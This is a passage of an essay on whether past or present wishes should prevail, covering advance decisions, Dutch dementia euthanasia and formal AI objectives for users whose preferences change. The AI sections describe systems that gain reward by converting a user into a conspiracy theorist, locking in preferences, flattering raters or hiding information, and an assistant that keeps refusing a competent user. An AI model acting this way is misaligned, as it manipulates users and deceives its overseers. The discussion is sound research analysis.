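The section doesn't rank past and present wishes against each other. Suppose a lifelong vegetarian with dementia starts reaching for the sausages on other people's plates. Her carer has to consider both her old principles and her evident liking for sausages, and the Act leaves him to weigh them.

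A person who wants her earlier wish to prevail can make what the Act calls an advance decision, which, unlike advance directives in general, can only refuse treatment. If it is valid and applies to the treatment in question, it has the same effect as a refusal by a patient with capacity, even if treatment would be in her best interests. To refuse life-sustaining treatment, she must put the decision in writing, sign it before a witness, and state that it applies even if her life is at risk. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Advance Decisions* (2026) warns that if she gets these formalities wrong, a court may override views that seem clear and strongly held.

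A patient can withdraw an advance decision to refuse treatment at any time while she has capacity, and she doesn't need to do so in writing. The decision also loses its force if she later gives someone a power of attorney over the same treatment, or if she "has done anything else clearly inconsistent" with its remaining her fixed decision. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* give the example of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood transfusions on religious grounds, then converts to Islam and marries a Muslim but forgets to destroy her written refusal. Doctors can take her conversion into account.

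The example resembles a real case from before the Act, HE v A Hospital NHS Trust (2003), which *Questioning the validity of an advanced decision to refuse treatment* discusses. A young woman had signed a refusal of blood as a Jehovah's Witness. She later became engaged to a Muslim man and agreed to return to Islam, the religion of her birth. When she fell gravely ill and could not speak for herself, her father asked the High Court to allow a transfusion. Her refusal was to stay in force until she revoked it in writing, but Mr Justice Munby held that nobody can make such a refusal irrevocable and declared that the doctors could treat her.

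That woman could have changed her mind in the ordinary way, and the evidence suggested that she had. The effect of inconsistent conduct is much less clear when a person acts that way only after losing capacity. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *When is an advance decision to refuse treatment not binding?* calls the Act ambiguous on this point. Kitzinger (2025) notes that the other ways of undoing an advance decision, withdrawing it or appointing an attorney, require capacity. One could infer that inconsistent conduct requires it too, or that the drafters deliberately left the requirement out. Christie (2019), in *Advance decisions, dementia and subsequent inconsistent behaviour*, calls for greater clarity about how the provision applies to people with dementia.

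If Margo were an English patient, a good deal would depend on whether conduct without capacity counts. Her happiness alone is surely not inconsistent with a decision she made for that condition. But if she held out her hand for the antibiotics and asked the nurse to make her better, the answer would matter. If such conduct counts, her request might cancel her decision, and few directives about dementia would be secure. If it doesn't, the nurse may have to refuse her.

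Under the Act, an advance decision also doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds for believing that circumstances exist which the person did not anticipate, and which would have affected her decision if she had. Someone who pictured dementia only as misery may not have anticipated being as cheerful as Margo. A woman who writes that she refuses treatment "even if I seem happy" has shown that she considered that possibility.

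In doubtful cases the Court of Protection, which hears disputes under the Act, can decide whether the advance decision is valid. Legal Action Group explains that doctors may provide life-sustaining treatment in the meantime. They can stop if the court upholds her refusal, but they could not reverse her death if they withheld treatment and the court then found the refusal invalid.

### The Dutch case

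A Dutch law that took effect in 2002 allows a doctor to end a patient's life at her request only if her suffering is unbearable, with no prospect of improvement, and her request is voluntary and well considered. If she can no longer express her will, a written request she made while competent can take the place of a spoken one.

*First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2019) describes the case that tested this rule. Doctors diagnosed a woman with Alzheimer's disease in October 2012. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and the woman was determined to avoid the same end. She signed a request for euthanasia and discussed it repeatedly with her family and her general practitioner (GP). In January 2016 the GP judged that she could no longer decide about euthanasia, and soon afterwards she went into a nursing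 home. She cried often, wandered the corridors day and night and hammered on the doors until her hands hurt. Up to twenty times a day she said that she wanted to die.

At other times, however, she said it was too soon. Buijsen, in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, reports that when the nursing-home doctor asked whether she wanted to die, she several times gave answers like "not now". A colleague who visited found her cheerful. The doctor consulted two independent physicians, who agreed that the euthanasia could go ahead. In April 2016 the doctor secretly put a sedative in the woman's coffee. The woman drew back when the doctor inserted the drip, and tried to sit up while the drug was going in. Her family held her down while the doctor finished.

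Her written request was also not entirely clear. In the first version she asked for euthanasia when she was "still somewhat competent" and could no longer live at home with her husband. In 2015 she changed the condition to when she herself considered the time right, and she ended with a reference to euthanasia "at my request". The new version could mean that she wanted to choose the moment herself, or that she wanted to die once she had to enter a nursing home.

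The review committee and the medical disciplinary boards thought the doctor should not have acted on such an ambiguous request, and the boards ultimately gave her a warning. The criminal court cleared her. It reasoned that if the woman had wanted euthanasia only while she could still choose the moment, her document would have been pointless, since it would only have announced that she would make a request later. On 21 April 2020, the Dutch Supreme Court (2020) upheld the criminal court's decision and set aside the boards' ruling. The appeals served only to clarify the law, so they had no legal effect on the doctor.

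The Court set out when a doctor may act on such a request:

- The patient must have asked specifically for euthanasia in the situation where advanced dementia prevents her from expressing her will. If she isn't suffering unbearably from a physical illness, the request must also show that she regards that state as unbearable in itself.
- The doctor may interpret the wording in the light of other evidence of what the patient meant.
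- The patient must actually be suffering unbearably now. A description of the suffering she expected isn't enough.
- If her behaviour or words show that her condition is not the one she described, the doctor can't carry out the request.
- The doctor should consult two independent physicians instead of the usual one, and may sedate the patient beforehand if she is likely to react unpredictably.

A doctor is always free to refuse.

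The fourth condition gives the patient's later words an unusual role. Ministerie van VWS's *Geestelijke gezondheidszorg* (2020), a letter in which the ministers of health and justice explained the rulings to parliament, states that what a patient says after losing capacity does not withdraw her request. It can still be evidence that she isn't in the situation she wrote about, or isn't suffering unbearably. Doubts she expressed while she still had capacity can count as a withdrawal, according to guidance from the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie, the committees that review every reported case.

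In practice, a calm, repeated "I want to live" may well stop a doctor whether it counts as a withdrawal or only as evidence of what the patient wants. But the difference can matter in a case like this one, where the patient says "not now" in the morning and begs to die in the afternoon. If her words were a withdrawal, one clear refusal would be enough to stop the doctor. Because they are only evidence, the doctor can weigh them alongside everything else she has seen. That seems the right way to treat remarks that contradict each other within hours, though it gives the doctor a great deal of power to decide what the patient's words mean.

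Buijsen objects that a patient who can still say no has not lost the ability to express her will. He points out that the doctor admitted she would have gone ahead even if the woman had said she didn't want to die. He also finds it incomprehensible that neither ruling mentions the patient's fundamental rights, including her right to life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

Asscher and van de Vathorst want to change the law in the other direction. As they read it, earlier and current interests must both favour euthanasia, so a contented patient can't receive it whatever she wrote in advance. They think a doctor would still be morally right to follow her request. They argue that someone who writes an advance request should have considered that she might be happy with dementia, and that many people who write one regard that prospect as a nightmare. This applies Dworkin's argument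 about withholding treatment to killing. It relies on an assumption about what people foresaw, and in the Hague case the review committee and the disciplinary boards disagreed with the criminal court even about whether the woman's request was clear enough to act on.

Dutch doctors rarely act on an earlier written request for euthanasia once a patient can no longer decide. According to Ministerie van VWS's *Aanbieding RTE jaarverslag 2025* (2026), they reported 499 cases of euthanasia for patients with dementia in 2025, and 492 of those patients could still decide for themselves. The review committees assessed 11 cases that year in which an earlier written request replaced a spoken one. Expertisecentrum Euthanasie's *2025 in beeld* (2026), the annual review of a Dutch centre that advises doctors on euthanasia, describes a nursing-home patient whose children pressed for it because she had a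 directive and had never wanted to live like this. Her doctor saw no present suffering and said she was lying comfortably in bed. The centre's adviser supported his decision not to proceed.

### Asking in advance to be overruled

Most people with dementia never recover to say whether others made the right decisions for them, but people with bipolar disorder usually can after a manic episode. During an episode, someone may feel better than ever, spend her savings and refuse all treatment, then a month later wish that her doctors had stopped her. Some people therefore write a self-binding directive, which instructs doctors to treat them even if they object at the time. Philosophers often call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them.

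Washington State law lets a person state in a mental health directive that she cannot revoke it while she is incapacitated, and consent in advance to a hospital stay. If she then refuses to go in, staff may admit her only after two professionals find that she lacks capacity and a doctor determines that no less restrictive setting would do. They can keep her under the directive for up to fourteen days, and she can ask a court to release her at once. If she regains capacity and wants to leave, they have to let her go unless another law allows them to detain her.

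Tania Gergel and colleagues asked people in Britain with bipolar disorder about such directives, and published the results in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2021. Of the 565 people who explained their views, 82 per cent were in favour, and most of these said it was because their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. Those who were against worried about how the directives would work in practice and about human rights, and some thought their wishes during an episode were valid too. The respondents had chosen to take part, so their views may not be typical. The survey also did not measure how often a directive prevents harm or how patients feel after doctors have used one against them.

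The main reason they gave was that they think mania makes them act against what they care about, rather than changing what they care about, much as terror tempts Pettigrew's dying atheist to send for a priest. If they are right, the directive protects something they still care about, and following it doesn't show that a lost desire still counts.

### What the rules have in common

| Case | Could she decide when she changed? | Did the earlier wish foresee the change? | What is at stake | Wish that prevails |
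|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman who left the Jehovah's Witnesses (England) | Yes | No | A blood transfusion | Later |
| Contented patient who refused treatment (England) | No | Depends on her wording | Letting her die | Earlier, if valid and applicable |
| Contented patient who asked for euthanasia (Netherlands) | No | Perhaps | Ending her life | Later |
| Distressed patient in The Hague (Netherlands) | No | Yes, according to the criminal court | Ending her life | Earlier |
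| Manic patient (Washington State) | No | Yes | Up to fourteen days in hospital | Earlier |

Under all of these laws, a person's later wish takes precedence if she had the capacity to change her mind. It doesn't matter how many years she held the earlier one, although we did count years for the Venice donor. This weakly supports Brandt's view that a person need not consult desires she has given up. The support is weak because a law can let people abandon their old wishes simply to leave such decisions to them, without implying that the old wishes have no bearing on their good.

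For people who lost capacity before they changed, the wording of the earlier wish is crucial. Parfit asked whether someone would want a thing even if she stopped wanting it. The Dutch rules require an answer to a similar question, since the request must cover the time when the patient can no longer speak for herself, and a person in Washington has to choose explicitly to give up her power to revoke. If someone never considered the matter, her silence doesn't bind anybody. This seems fair, because it is often unclear whether an ordinary wish was meant to hold even if the person stopped wanting it, and whoever acted on it would otherwise have to guess.

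We should want more evidence before following an old wish over a present one when the act is graver and harder to reverse. A fortnight in hospital is a serious loss of freedom, but the patient can revoke her directive afterwards. But irreversibility can't explain why the two contented patients fare differently, since both would die. The difference seems to be that one has refused something doctors would do to her, while the other has asked a doctor to kill her. A person's refusal can oblige others to leave her alone even when they think she is wrong, but a request for help leaves the helper free to consider the patient's present condition and decline.

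Delay isn't neutral in these cases either. Doctors who treat Margo while a court considers her directive can stop later, but by then she will have lived longer than she had wanted. If she lives contentedly for another five years, she will have had the last years she tried to avoid, probably without ever knowing it.

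## Formal goals for an AI whose user's preferences change

A doctor who has to choose between a patient's earlier and later wishes can look at the patient and reconsider. Engineers who build an AI assistant often have to make that choice in advance, because they train the system to maximize some measure of how well it serves its users. That measure determines which preferences count when a user's preferences change. Unlike Margo's doctors, an assistant that talks to someone every day may also cause the change.

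In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) treat changing preferences as a mathematical problem. They ask which preferences an assistant should serve when, for example, a user tells it to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food and later makes such a request.

### A reward function that can change

The Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of sequential choices. At each step, the system is in some state, takes an action and moves to a new state. A reward function assigns each step a number, with higher numbers for better steps. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, known as the horizon.

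The standard model has a single reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each "cognitive state" the user could be in. A cognitive state includes anything about the user that affects how she rates the system's behaviour, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change this state as well as the outside world, so they can affect which reward function she has.

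The paper informally defines a user's reward function as whatever the best available technique would learn from how she would now rate every possible step. On this definition, reward functions change more easily than the desires philosophers discuss. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another, and a learning technique may record this as a new reward function. The paper acknowledges that calling this a change of preference seems strange, but argues that it is very hard in practice to separate preferences from everything else that affects people's ratings.

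A user whose preferences change has several reward functions, and these may favour different policies. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every version of themselves the user could become. The engineers then have to choose an objective, a rule that gives each possible course of events a single score, and in doing so they decide which versions' ratings count.

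### Bob and the conspiracy content

In one of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing him the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and stopping turns him back. Before he is converted, Bob never wants to see such content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, but once converted he always wants to see it, even if he were to stop being one.

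Bob rates a step of conspiracy content at −100 before his conversion and at 100 after it. For a mathematically identical example, the paper gives the ratings of inaction as 10 before the change and −100 after it. We can arrange three steps of conspiracy content in a grid like Bykvist's.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at step 1 (unconverted) | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Bob at step 2 (converted) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
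| Bob at step 3 (converted) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the system does nothing, Bob never changes, and every number in the grid is 10.

If the engineers score each step by how Bob rates it at the time, they add up the diagonal, which gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 for converting him and 30 for leaving him alone. Compared with leaving him alone, converting him loses 110 points on the first step and gains 90 on each later one. Converting him therefore scores lower over two steps, 0 against 20, but higher over any longer horizon, and over ten steps it scores 800 against 100. This goal favors converting Bob even if nobody intends him to become a conspiracy theorist, because the system can change his ratings and a converted Bob gives higher ones.

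Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for cases in which a user has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the long-run average reward per step is higher after the change than it could be without it, every optimal policy changes the user when the horizon is long enough. Changing her loses only a limited amount of reward, while the gain recurs at every step.

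If only the final Bob's ratings count, the engineers add up the bottom row. Conversion scores 300, because the converted Bob approves even of the step that converted him, and converting him is worthwhile even with a horizon of a single step. If only the initial Bob's ratings count, they add up the top row, where conversion scores −300, so the best policy is to leave him alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the engineers learned his preferences, the best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

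Giving some weight to what Bob thinks at one time about other times, as Bykvist does for a life as a whole, doesn't protect him either. The off-diagonal numbers add up to 200 if the system converts him and 60 if it doesn't. With a weight of *w* on them, conversion scores 100 + 200*w* and inaction scores 30 + 60*w*, so conversion scores higher whatever the weight. The converted Bob's evaluations fill two of the three rows, and would fill nearly all of them over a longer horizon.

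Carroll and colleagues point out that if Bob rated the first step far below −100, to reflect how bad becoming a conspiracy theorist is for him, the converted Bob could raise his own ratings in response, and so on without end. They also note that adding Bob's ratings from before and after his conversion assumes that we can compare them, which some philosophers and economists dispute. Bykvist also assumes that attitudes held at different times can be compared.

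The example also creates a difficulty for theories of well-being. Someone who judges each life by how the person feels while leading it, as Heathwood does in the case of the Brand-New Life, seems to have to accept that conversion is better for Bob if his ratings are accurate. They can still say that the system would wrong Bob by converting him, but an engineer who uses their theory as the system's objective leaves out that wrong.

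### Eight objectives

The paper compares eight objectives. In the formulas below, *r*(*v*, *t*) is the rating that version *v* of the user gives to step *t*. The user's version is *v*₀ at the start, *v*ₜ at step *t*, and *v*ₑ at the end.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Plain meaning | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ *r*(*v*ₜ, *t*) | Each step counts as the user rates it at the time | It can pay to turn her into someone who gives higher ratings |
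| Final reward | Σₜ *r*(*v*ₑ, *t*) | The user at the end rates everything | Her earlier objections to being changed count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Σₜ *r*(*v*₀, *t*) | The user at the start rates everything | It can lock in her starting preferences or leave her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σᵥ P(*v*ₜ = *v* under inaction) × *r*(*v*, *t*) | Each step counts as she would have rated it without the system | It can't aim at changes that only the system could bring about, and it may still lead her into a life she dislikes |
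| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ *r*(*v*ₜ, *t*), using only policies under which her preferences develop as they would under inaction | Please her at each moment without influencing what she wants | It rules out welcome changes too, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | *r*(*v*ₜ, *t*), one step at a time | Only her rating of the present step counts | Influence that pays at once still pays, and the system can't plan ahead |
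| Privileged reward | Σₜ *r*(*v*⋆, *t*) for one chosen version *v*⋆ | The "right" version of her rates everything | Somebody has to decide which version that is |
| ParetoUD | Any policy that every *v* rates at least as high as inaction, if no other such policy is better for some *v* and worse for none | Do only what no version of her would like less than inaction | Often only inaction passes |

Some of these objectives resemble ways engineers already train AI systems, although the comparison depends on simplifying assumptions. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward, since people click according to what they want at that moment. Engineers commonly train chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers. Carroll and colleagues liken this to final reward, because people judge an answer after it has had its effect. Such training could therefore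 reward a chatbot for flattering the judges or hiding information from them.

Myopic reward gives a system no reason to change what the user will want later, because it counts only the current step, but it can still encourage clickbait. Clickbait gets a click now and leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, a loss that a system with a longer horizon would take into account. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. However, a longer horizon may also reward a system for encouraging addictive habits. It can be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. A recommender may choose one video at a time, but if its engineers score each choice by the length of the whole viewing session and keep retraining it, it may end up with much the same policy as one that plans ahead.

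The paper also works out the best policy under each objective for Bob and for Derek, a would-be poet whom the system can encourage to write.

| Objective | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him (horizon over two steps) | Leave him alone |
| Final | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step, then stop |
| Initial | Leave him alone, unless he starts out converted | Encourage him throughout |
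| Natural shifts | Leave him alone | Encourage him throughout |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | Leave him alone, unless he is already converted | Encourage him throughout |
| Privileged | Depends on the chosen version | Depends on the chosen version |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

However, leaving people alone isn't always right. Diana, tired on the sofa, doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudge and would want others like it. Many people would side with Diana after she exercises and with Bob before his conversion. Since the ratings and the effects of each action are the same in both cases, no general formula that uses only these can give both answers.

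People may distinguish the two cases because they think exercise is worthwhile and conspiracy theories are false, or because a nudge seems a fairer way to change someone. The numbers don't include either consideration. A desire theorist has a similar difficulty, since she can't tell which changes of desire are improvements just from how strong the desires are and whether they are fulfilled.

### When every version of the user agrees

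ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguously desirable") avoids this problem by acting only when no version of the person thinks acting is worse than doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The versions of Taylor disagree about which career is better, but they all think staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career. The objective depends only on how each version ranks a policy against inaction, so it doesn't require comparing how strong different versions' preferences are.

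Maximizing real-time reward can lead a system to act against a preference that its user holds in every state. Suppose that a user rates inaction at 5 and being influenced at 0, and that influence moves her to a second state where she rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. She prefers inaction in both states, but inaction returns her to the first. Over three steps, inaction scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. This is a mild form of Bricker's complacency pill, since the system gains by making her easier to please. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect her consistent preference for inaction.

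Bykvist's example of a man who would hate married life and love single life, yet would prefer being married whether he was married or single, shows that unanimity isn't always a safe guide. If he would stay single without the assistant's help, ParetoUD allows the assistant to bring about the marriage and forbids it from doing nothing. Maximizing real-time reward over a long enough horizon would leave him single.

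Carroll and colleagues say that ParetoUD guarantees no harm to any version of the user. This is true if harm means getting something that version likes less than inaction, but not if it means living a worse life by the standards a person has while living it. The two examples suggest that agreement between versions and contentment at the time are separate considerations, and that an assistant guided by either one alone can go badly wrong.

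### The poet with an AI assistant

Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life and rate each further step of it at −10.

Under initial reward, the assistant does best by getting Derek to write and then keeping him at it. Derek can only get the life he initially wanted by becoming someone who doesn't want it. The assistant therefore gains by changing him even though his initial preferences are the fixed standard, which engineers might not expect. Carroll and colleagues note that one can construct similar cases in which the later person is arbitrarily unhappy.

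Under final reward, the assistant does best by encouraging Derek until the last step and then stopping, presumably because he then recovers his ambition and approves in retrospect of the poetry he disliked writing. Under natural shifts reward, the assistant also keeps him writing. He would have stayed ambitious without the assistant, so every step is evaluated by his ambitious preferences.

The paper adapts this example from Parfit, who lost his wish to write poetry without fulfilling it and didn't come to dislike poetry. Derek, by contrast, loses his ambition only when it is fulfilled. Derek's case is closer to Bykvist's marriage example, in which a person always prefers the life she isn't leading. It is also a poor test of whether abandoned desires count, because a reader who objects to the assistant's conduct may just be reacting to Derek's unhappiness.

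We can model a case closer to Parfit's poet by reusing the boy's rating of 6 for writing at forty and the man's rating of 3 for gardening, and setting their other ratings to 0. His preferences will change from the boy's to the man's whatever the assistant does. The assistant should get him to write under initial reward, and help him garden under real-time, final or natural shifts reward.

What ParetoUD allows depends on what he would do without the assistant. If he would garden anyway, his present preference for gardening rules out writing. If he would sit idle, which both versions rate at 0, each version accepts the other's favourite as no worse than idleness, so ParetoUD allows both and doesn't choose between them. Although ParetoUD is designed to be cautious, in this case it gives his lost wish the same standing as his present one, so the assistant could steer him into writing poems when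 he would rather garden.

The result also depends on when the assistant starts work. If it starts when the man is forty, he can no longer become the boy he was, so ParetoUD no longer includes the boy's wish. In the model, a user's "initial" preferences are the ones she has when the process starts, so they may be the ones she has today.

Carroll and colleagues list *Reasons and Persons* among works that implicitly use something similar to initial reward. This doesn't mean that Parfit recommends obeying past desires. His argument relies on our finding it hard to believe that a person must fulfil desires she has lost. The Present-aim Theory resembles initial reward if we apply it only once, at the start. If we apply it at every step, it follows the person's desires as they change.

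Carroll and colleagues also describe a variant of initial reward in which the system replans at every step from the user's current preferences. The assistant would then urge Derek to write while he was ambitious and stop urging him as soon as he disliked it. If he gave up poetry and recovered his ambition, it would start urging him again. The same kind of back-and-forth could make Fernando pay to join the charity scheme and pay again to leave it.

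### Wishes that apply only while they last

Carroll and colleagues' model has no direct way to represent a desire that is conditional on its own persistence, such as the wish to swim at moonrise if one still wants to then. This is an inference from the model's definitions, not a result they report. A rating depends on the state of the outside world, the system's action and the new outside state, but not on which version of the user is present at the time. So a user who asks for the swim in the afternoon has to give it a single rating, whether or not she will still want it at moonrise.

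An objective can take account of whether a desire has lasted, because it scores the whole course of events, including changes in the user. But each of the main objectives treats all desires alike. Real-time reward drops every desire the user has lost, much as the concurrence requirement does, while initial reward keeps every desire she started with, as if all of them were unconditional. People have both conditional and unconditional desires. Engineers could write an objective that treated the two differently, but they would have to find out which are which, and the ratings don't contain that information.

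Carroll and colleagues suggest it may be useful for reward functions to rate changes from one version of the user to another. If ratings could also depend on which version is present, we could use the swimmer's earlier values of 5 for a fulfilled desire, −5 for a frustrated one and 0 for a cancelled one.

This captures what she wants, but a system that maximises the score can gain by controlling whether her desire lasts. If a storm closes the beach, the assistant can raise the score from −5 to 0 by talking her out of wanting to swim. If the beach is open and she is losing interest, it can raise the score from 0 to 5 by keeping her interested. Someone whose bet holds only if the track is dry can't control the rain, but an assistant may well be able to influence a user's desires. Engineers would therefore need to combine the conditional rating with some limit on that influence.

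Another approach makes the reward depend on the order of events. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, describe a reward that a system earns only if dessert comes after the main course. A similar rule could reward the swim only if the user had said at moonrise that she still wanted to go. Such a rule is easy to check, but it replaces her desire with what she says about it, and an assistant might get a yes by choosing the right moment to ask.

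Klassen and colleagues also imagine an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. They suggest scoring it by multiplying together how well each friend has done at successive times, as though each friend at each time were a separate person. Multiplication favours even shares, since 5 × 5 is 25 but 9 × 1 is 9. Applied to one person's changing preferences, the rule would give each version of that person a turn. Taking turns makes sense for the friends, since all of them can enjoy a later dinner, but less sense for the poet, because the boy won't be there to enjoy the poems.

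### What later work adds

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, adopt the idea that a system's actions can change a user's preferences, but they object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real settings. Carroll and colleagues concede this. Kanwal and Tran overstate the point when they write that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD because it leaves the user's reward function unchanged. In the original model, a user's preferences can change on their own, and inaction fails ParetoUD whenever another policy is better for one version of the user and worse for none, as in Taylor's case.

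Instead of looking for a single correct objective, Kanwal and Tran would let a system pursue its best estimate of the user's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change her. They propose five:

- It should not create too much conflict between her momentary wants, goals, identity and values.
- She should not reject the course of events when she looks back from the end.
- Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline.
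- Her factual errors, where they affect her preferences, should not grow.
- When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The limit on factual errors might distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Conspiracy content presumably makes Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise doesn't do this to Diana's. Kanwal and Tran can draw this distinction because they represent beliefs separately from preferences. The limit on regret would not protect Bob, since he has no regrets after his conversion. It would not clearly protect Derek either, because his assistant could stop encouraging him just before he looked back.

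Kanwal and Tran try to limit how far and how fast a user's preferences move. At each step they measure the gap between her expected preferences and those she would have had under the baseline, and they cap both the gap and its sum over time. They describe the cap on the gap as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline. The cap on the sum penalises lasting changes more than brief ones. If a tutor gives a student a love of mathematics that puts her 2 units from the baseline, this uses 200 units of the allowance over a hundred steps, while a craze of the same size that lasts five steps uses only 10. Kanwal and Tran allow a different baseline in education, such as what a human tutor would have done, which would reduce this problem. But they leave the choice of baseline and all the numerical limits open, so their proposal doesn't yet determine what an assistant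 should do.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when a person's decisions about who should receive a kidney shift over time, the preferences an AI should follow depend on why they shifted. If her later decisions reflect well-formed preferences, engineers should take the change into account. If her preferences are still forming, engineers should keep presenting her with cases and follow the preferences she eventually arrives at. If she has stopped weighing all the information, engineers might ignore the change.

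These distinctions are useful for moral judgements, which people can make more or less carefully, but less so for Parfit's loss of interest in writing poems. He had wanted to write them for seventeen years, so the wish could hardly still have been forming, and when he lost it he hadn't overlooked anything or changed his view of poetry.

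## Which changes of mind an AI assistant should follow

Carroll and colleagues open their paper with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The example leaves open why she now wants the food. She might have recovered, decided that she cares more about other things, or just missed lunch. What the assistant should do seems to depend on which of these is true.

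### Her good and her authority over the assistant

Alice's good is separate from her authority, which is her right to decide what the assistant does on her behalf. The fast food may be bad for her, and a refusal might do her good, but she is entitled to order it and has withdrawn her permission for the assistant to refuse.

Her earlier request was a standing instruction, meant to apply when she later asked for something else. Merely ordering a burger doesn't withdraw it, since the instruction would be pointless if every request it was meant to override also cancelled it. But in the example she tells the assistant to disregard what she said before, and that is harder to set aside. English law lets a competent patient withdraw even a formal refusal of treatment at any time, so it would be odd if she couldn't withdraw an instruction about burgers.

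The table shows what four simple positions imply, two about her authority and two about her good. It assumes that she gave the instruction because of her health problems and otherwise meant it to hold whatever she later wanted, and that one meal makes little difference to her health.

| Why Alice now wants the food | Her latest request decides | Her standing instruction decides | Her good, counting only desires she still has | Her good, counting lost desires too |
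|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was on a temporary diet, which has ended | Help | Help | Help | Help |
| She has learned that her diagnosis was a mistake | Help | Help | Help | Help |
| She now values other things more than health | Help | Refuse | Help | Depends on the weight of the old wish |
| Her habits have slipped over a year | Help | Refuse | Help, if the old wish has gone | Depends on the weight of the old wish |
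| She is hungry late at night | Help | Refuse | Refuse, if her wish to eat well outweighs the craving | Refuse, on the same condition |
| She is too ill to weigh the decision | Help | Refuse | Depends on what she still wants | Refuse, if the old wish is strong enough |
| The assistant talked her out of caring | Help | Refuse | Help | Depends on the weight of the old wish |

### Lapsed conditions and new facts

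Suppose Alice's doctor put her on a strict diet before an operation. She has had the operation, and the doctor has lifted the diet. The assistant must help her order food and not treat the diet instruction as still in force. Even an assistant that served only her original preferences should do the same, since she would have said at the outset that the diet was for the operation.

The case is less clear if the supposed condition is that she still cares about her health. Parfit's test was whether a person wants something to happen even if she later stops wanting it. Nobody asked the boy who hoped to be a poet, but when Alice gives the instruction, an assistant could ask whether she wants it to refuse even if she says she has changed her mind. Her answer would be better evidence than a guess made months later, though it might depend on the wording. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people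 favoured a medical treatment when they heard its results as survival rates but not when they heard the same results as death rates.

New information also settles some cases. If the laboratory mixed up two blood samples and Alice was never ill, she would not have given the instruction had she known, so the assistant must help. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept that an assistant can sometimes serve the preferences a person would have if she knew more. They regard this as a partial solution because it works only when the change of mind comes entirely from learning something new.

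But Alice might have changed her mind because a video misled her into thinking her condition was harmless. An informed-desire theorist will say that her old instruction is a better guide to her good than her new request. The assistant must then tell her that the video is wrong. If she understands the correction and still wants the food, she has the same authority to choose as anyone who knowingly eats badly. The assistant may help her, and it must not keep refusing on the ground that a better-informed person would choose differently, because she is now informed.

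### Revised ideals and gradual drift

Suppose next that Alice is tired of weighing every meal. She has turned down so many invitations that she feels lonely, and she would rather eat what her friends eat and accept the risk. Parfit thinks a person can usually ignore a desire that rested on a value judgement she now rejects. Under Heathwood's concurrence requirement, the refusal would not benefit her by fulfilling her old wish, because she no longer has that wish.

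Other theorists might disagree about what is good for her. An objective list theorist who counts health as valuable in itself could say that she has changed for the worse. Moreno would give the old wish its full weight in her life as a whole. A concurrence theorist counts her future desires, so if the food makes a heart attack much more likely, that is bad for her because of everything she will want afterwards. But none of these claims implies that the assistant may overrule her. She is competent and has thought about the change, so the assistant must follow it, though it may state its concerns once.

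Drift is harder because Alice never decides to change her instruction. She asks for an exception on her birthday, then on Fridays, and after a year on most evenings. She has never withdrawn the instruction, but she now rarely wants the assistant to apply it. Tan and colleagues distinguish such drift from change through learning, and point out that the preferences it produces are no more informed or rational than the old ones. An assistant therefore can't assume that Alice's newer preference is better, nor that the older one is unless she thinks so. Parfit allowed that a person who sees a change in herself as a corruption has reason to follow her earlier ideal.

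So the assistant should find out how she sees it, perhaps by showing her the year's orders and asking whether she wants to keep, change or drop the instruction. In the meantime it may keep making the exceptions she asks for. It must not start refusing again without warning or delete the instruction without telling her, because either would make a decision for her that she hasn't considered.

### Impulses and impaired judgement

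On a bad evening Alice may crave the food and still want to be healthy. Both are present desires, so the dispute about past desires doesn't arise. She gave the instruction because she expected them to conflict. Kanwal and Tran review research on present bias, the tendency to give immediate rewards extra weight. People who plan to wait for the better of two distant rewards often switch to the earlier one as it comes close. Hunger also makes people more impatient.

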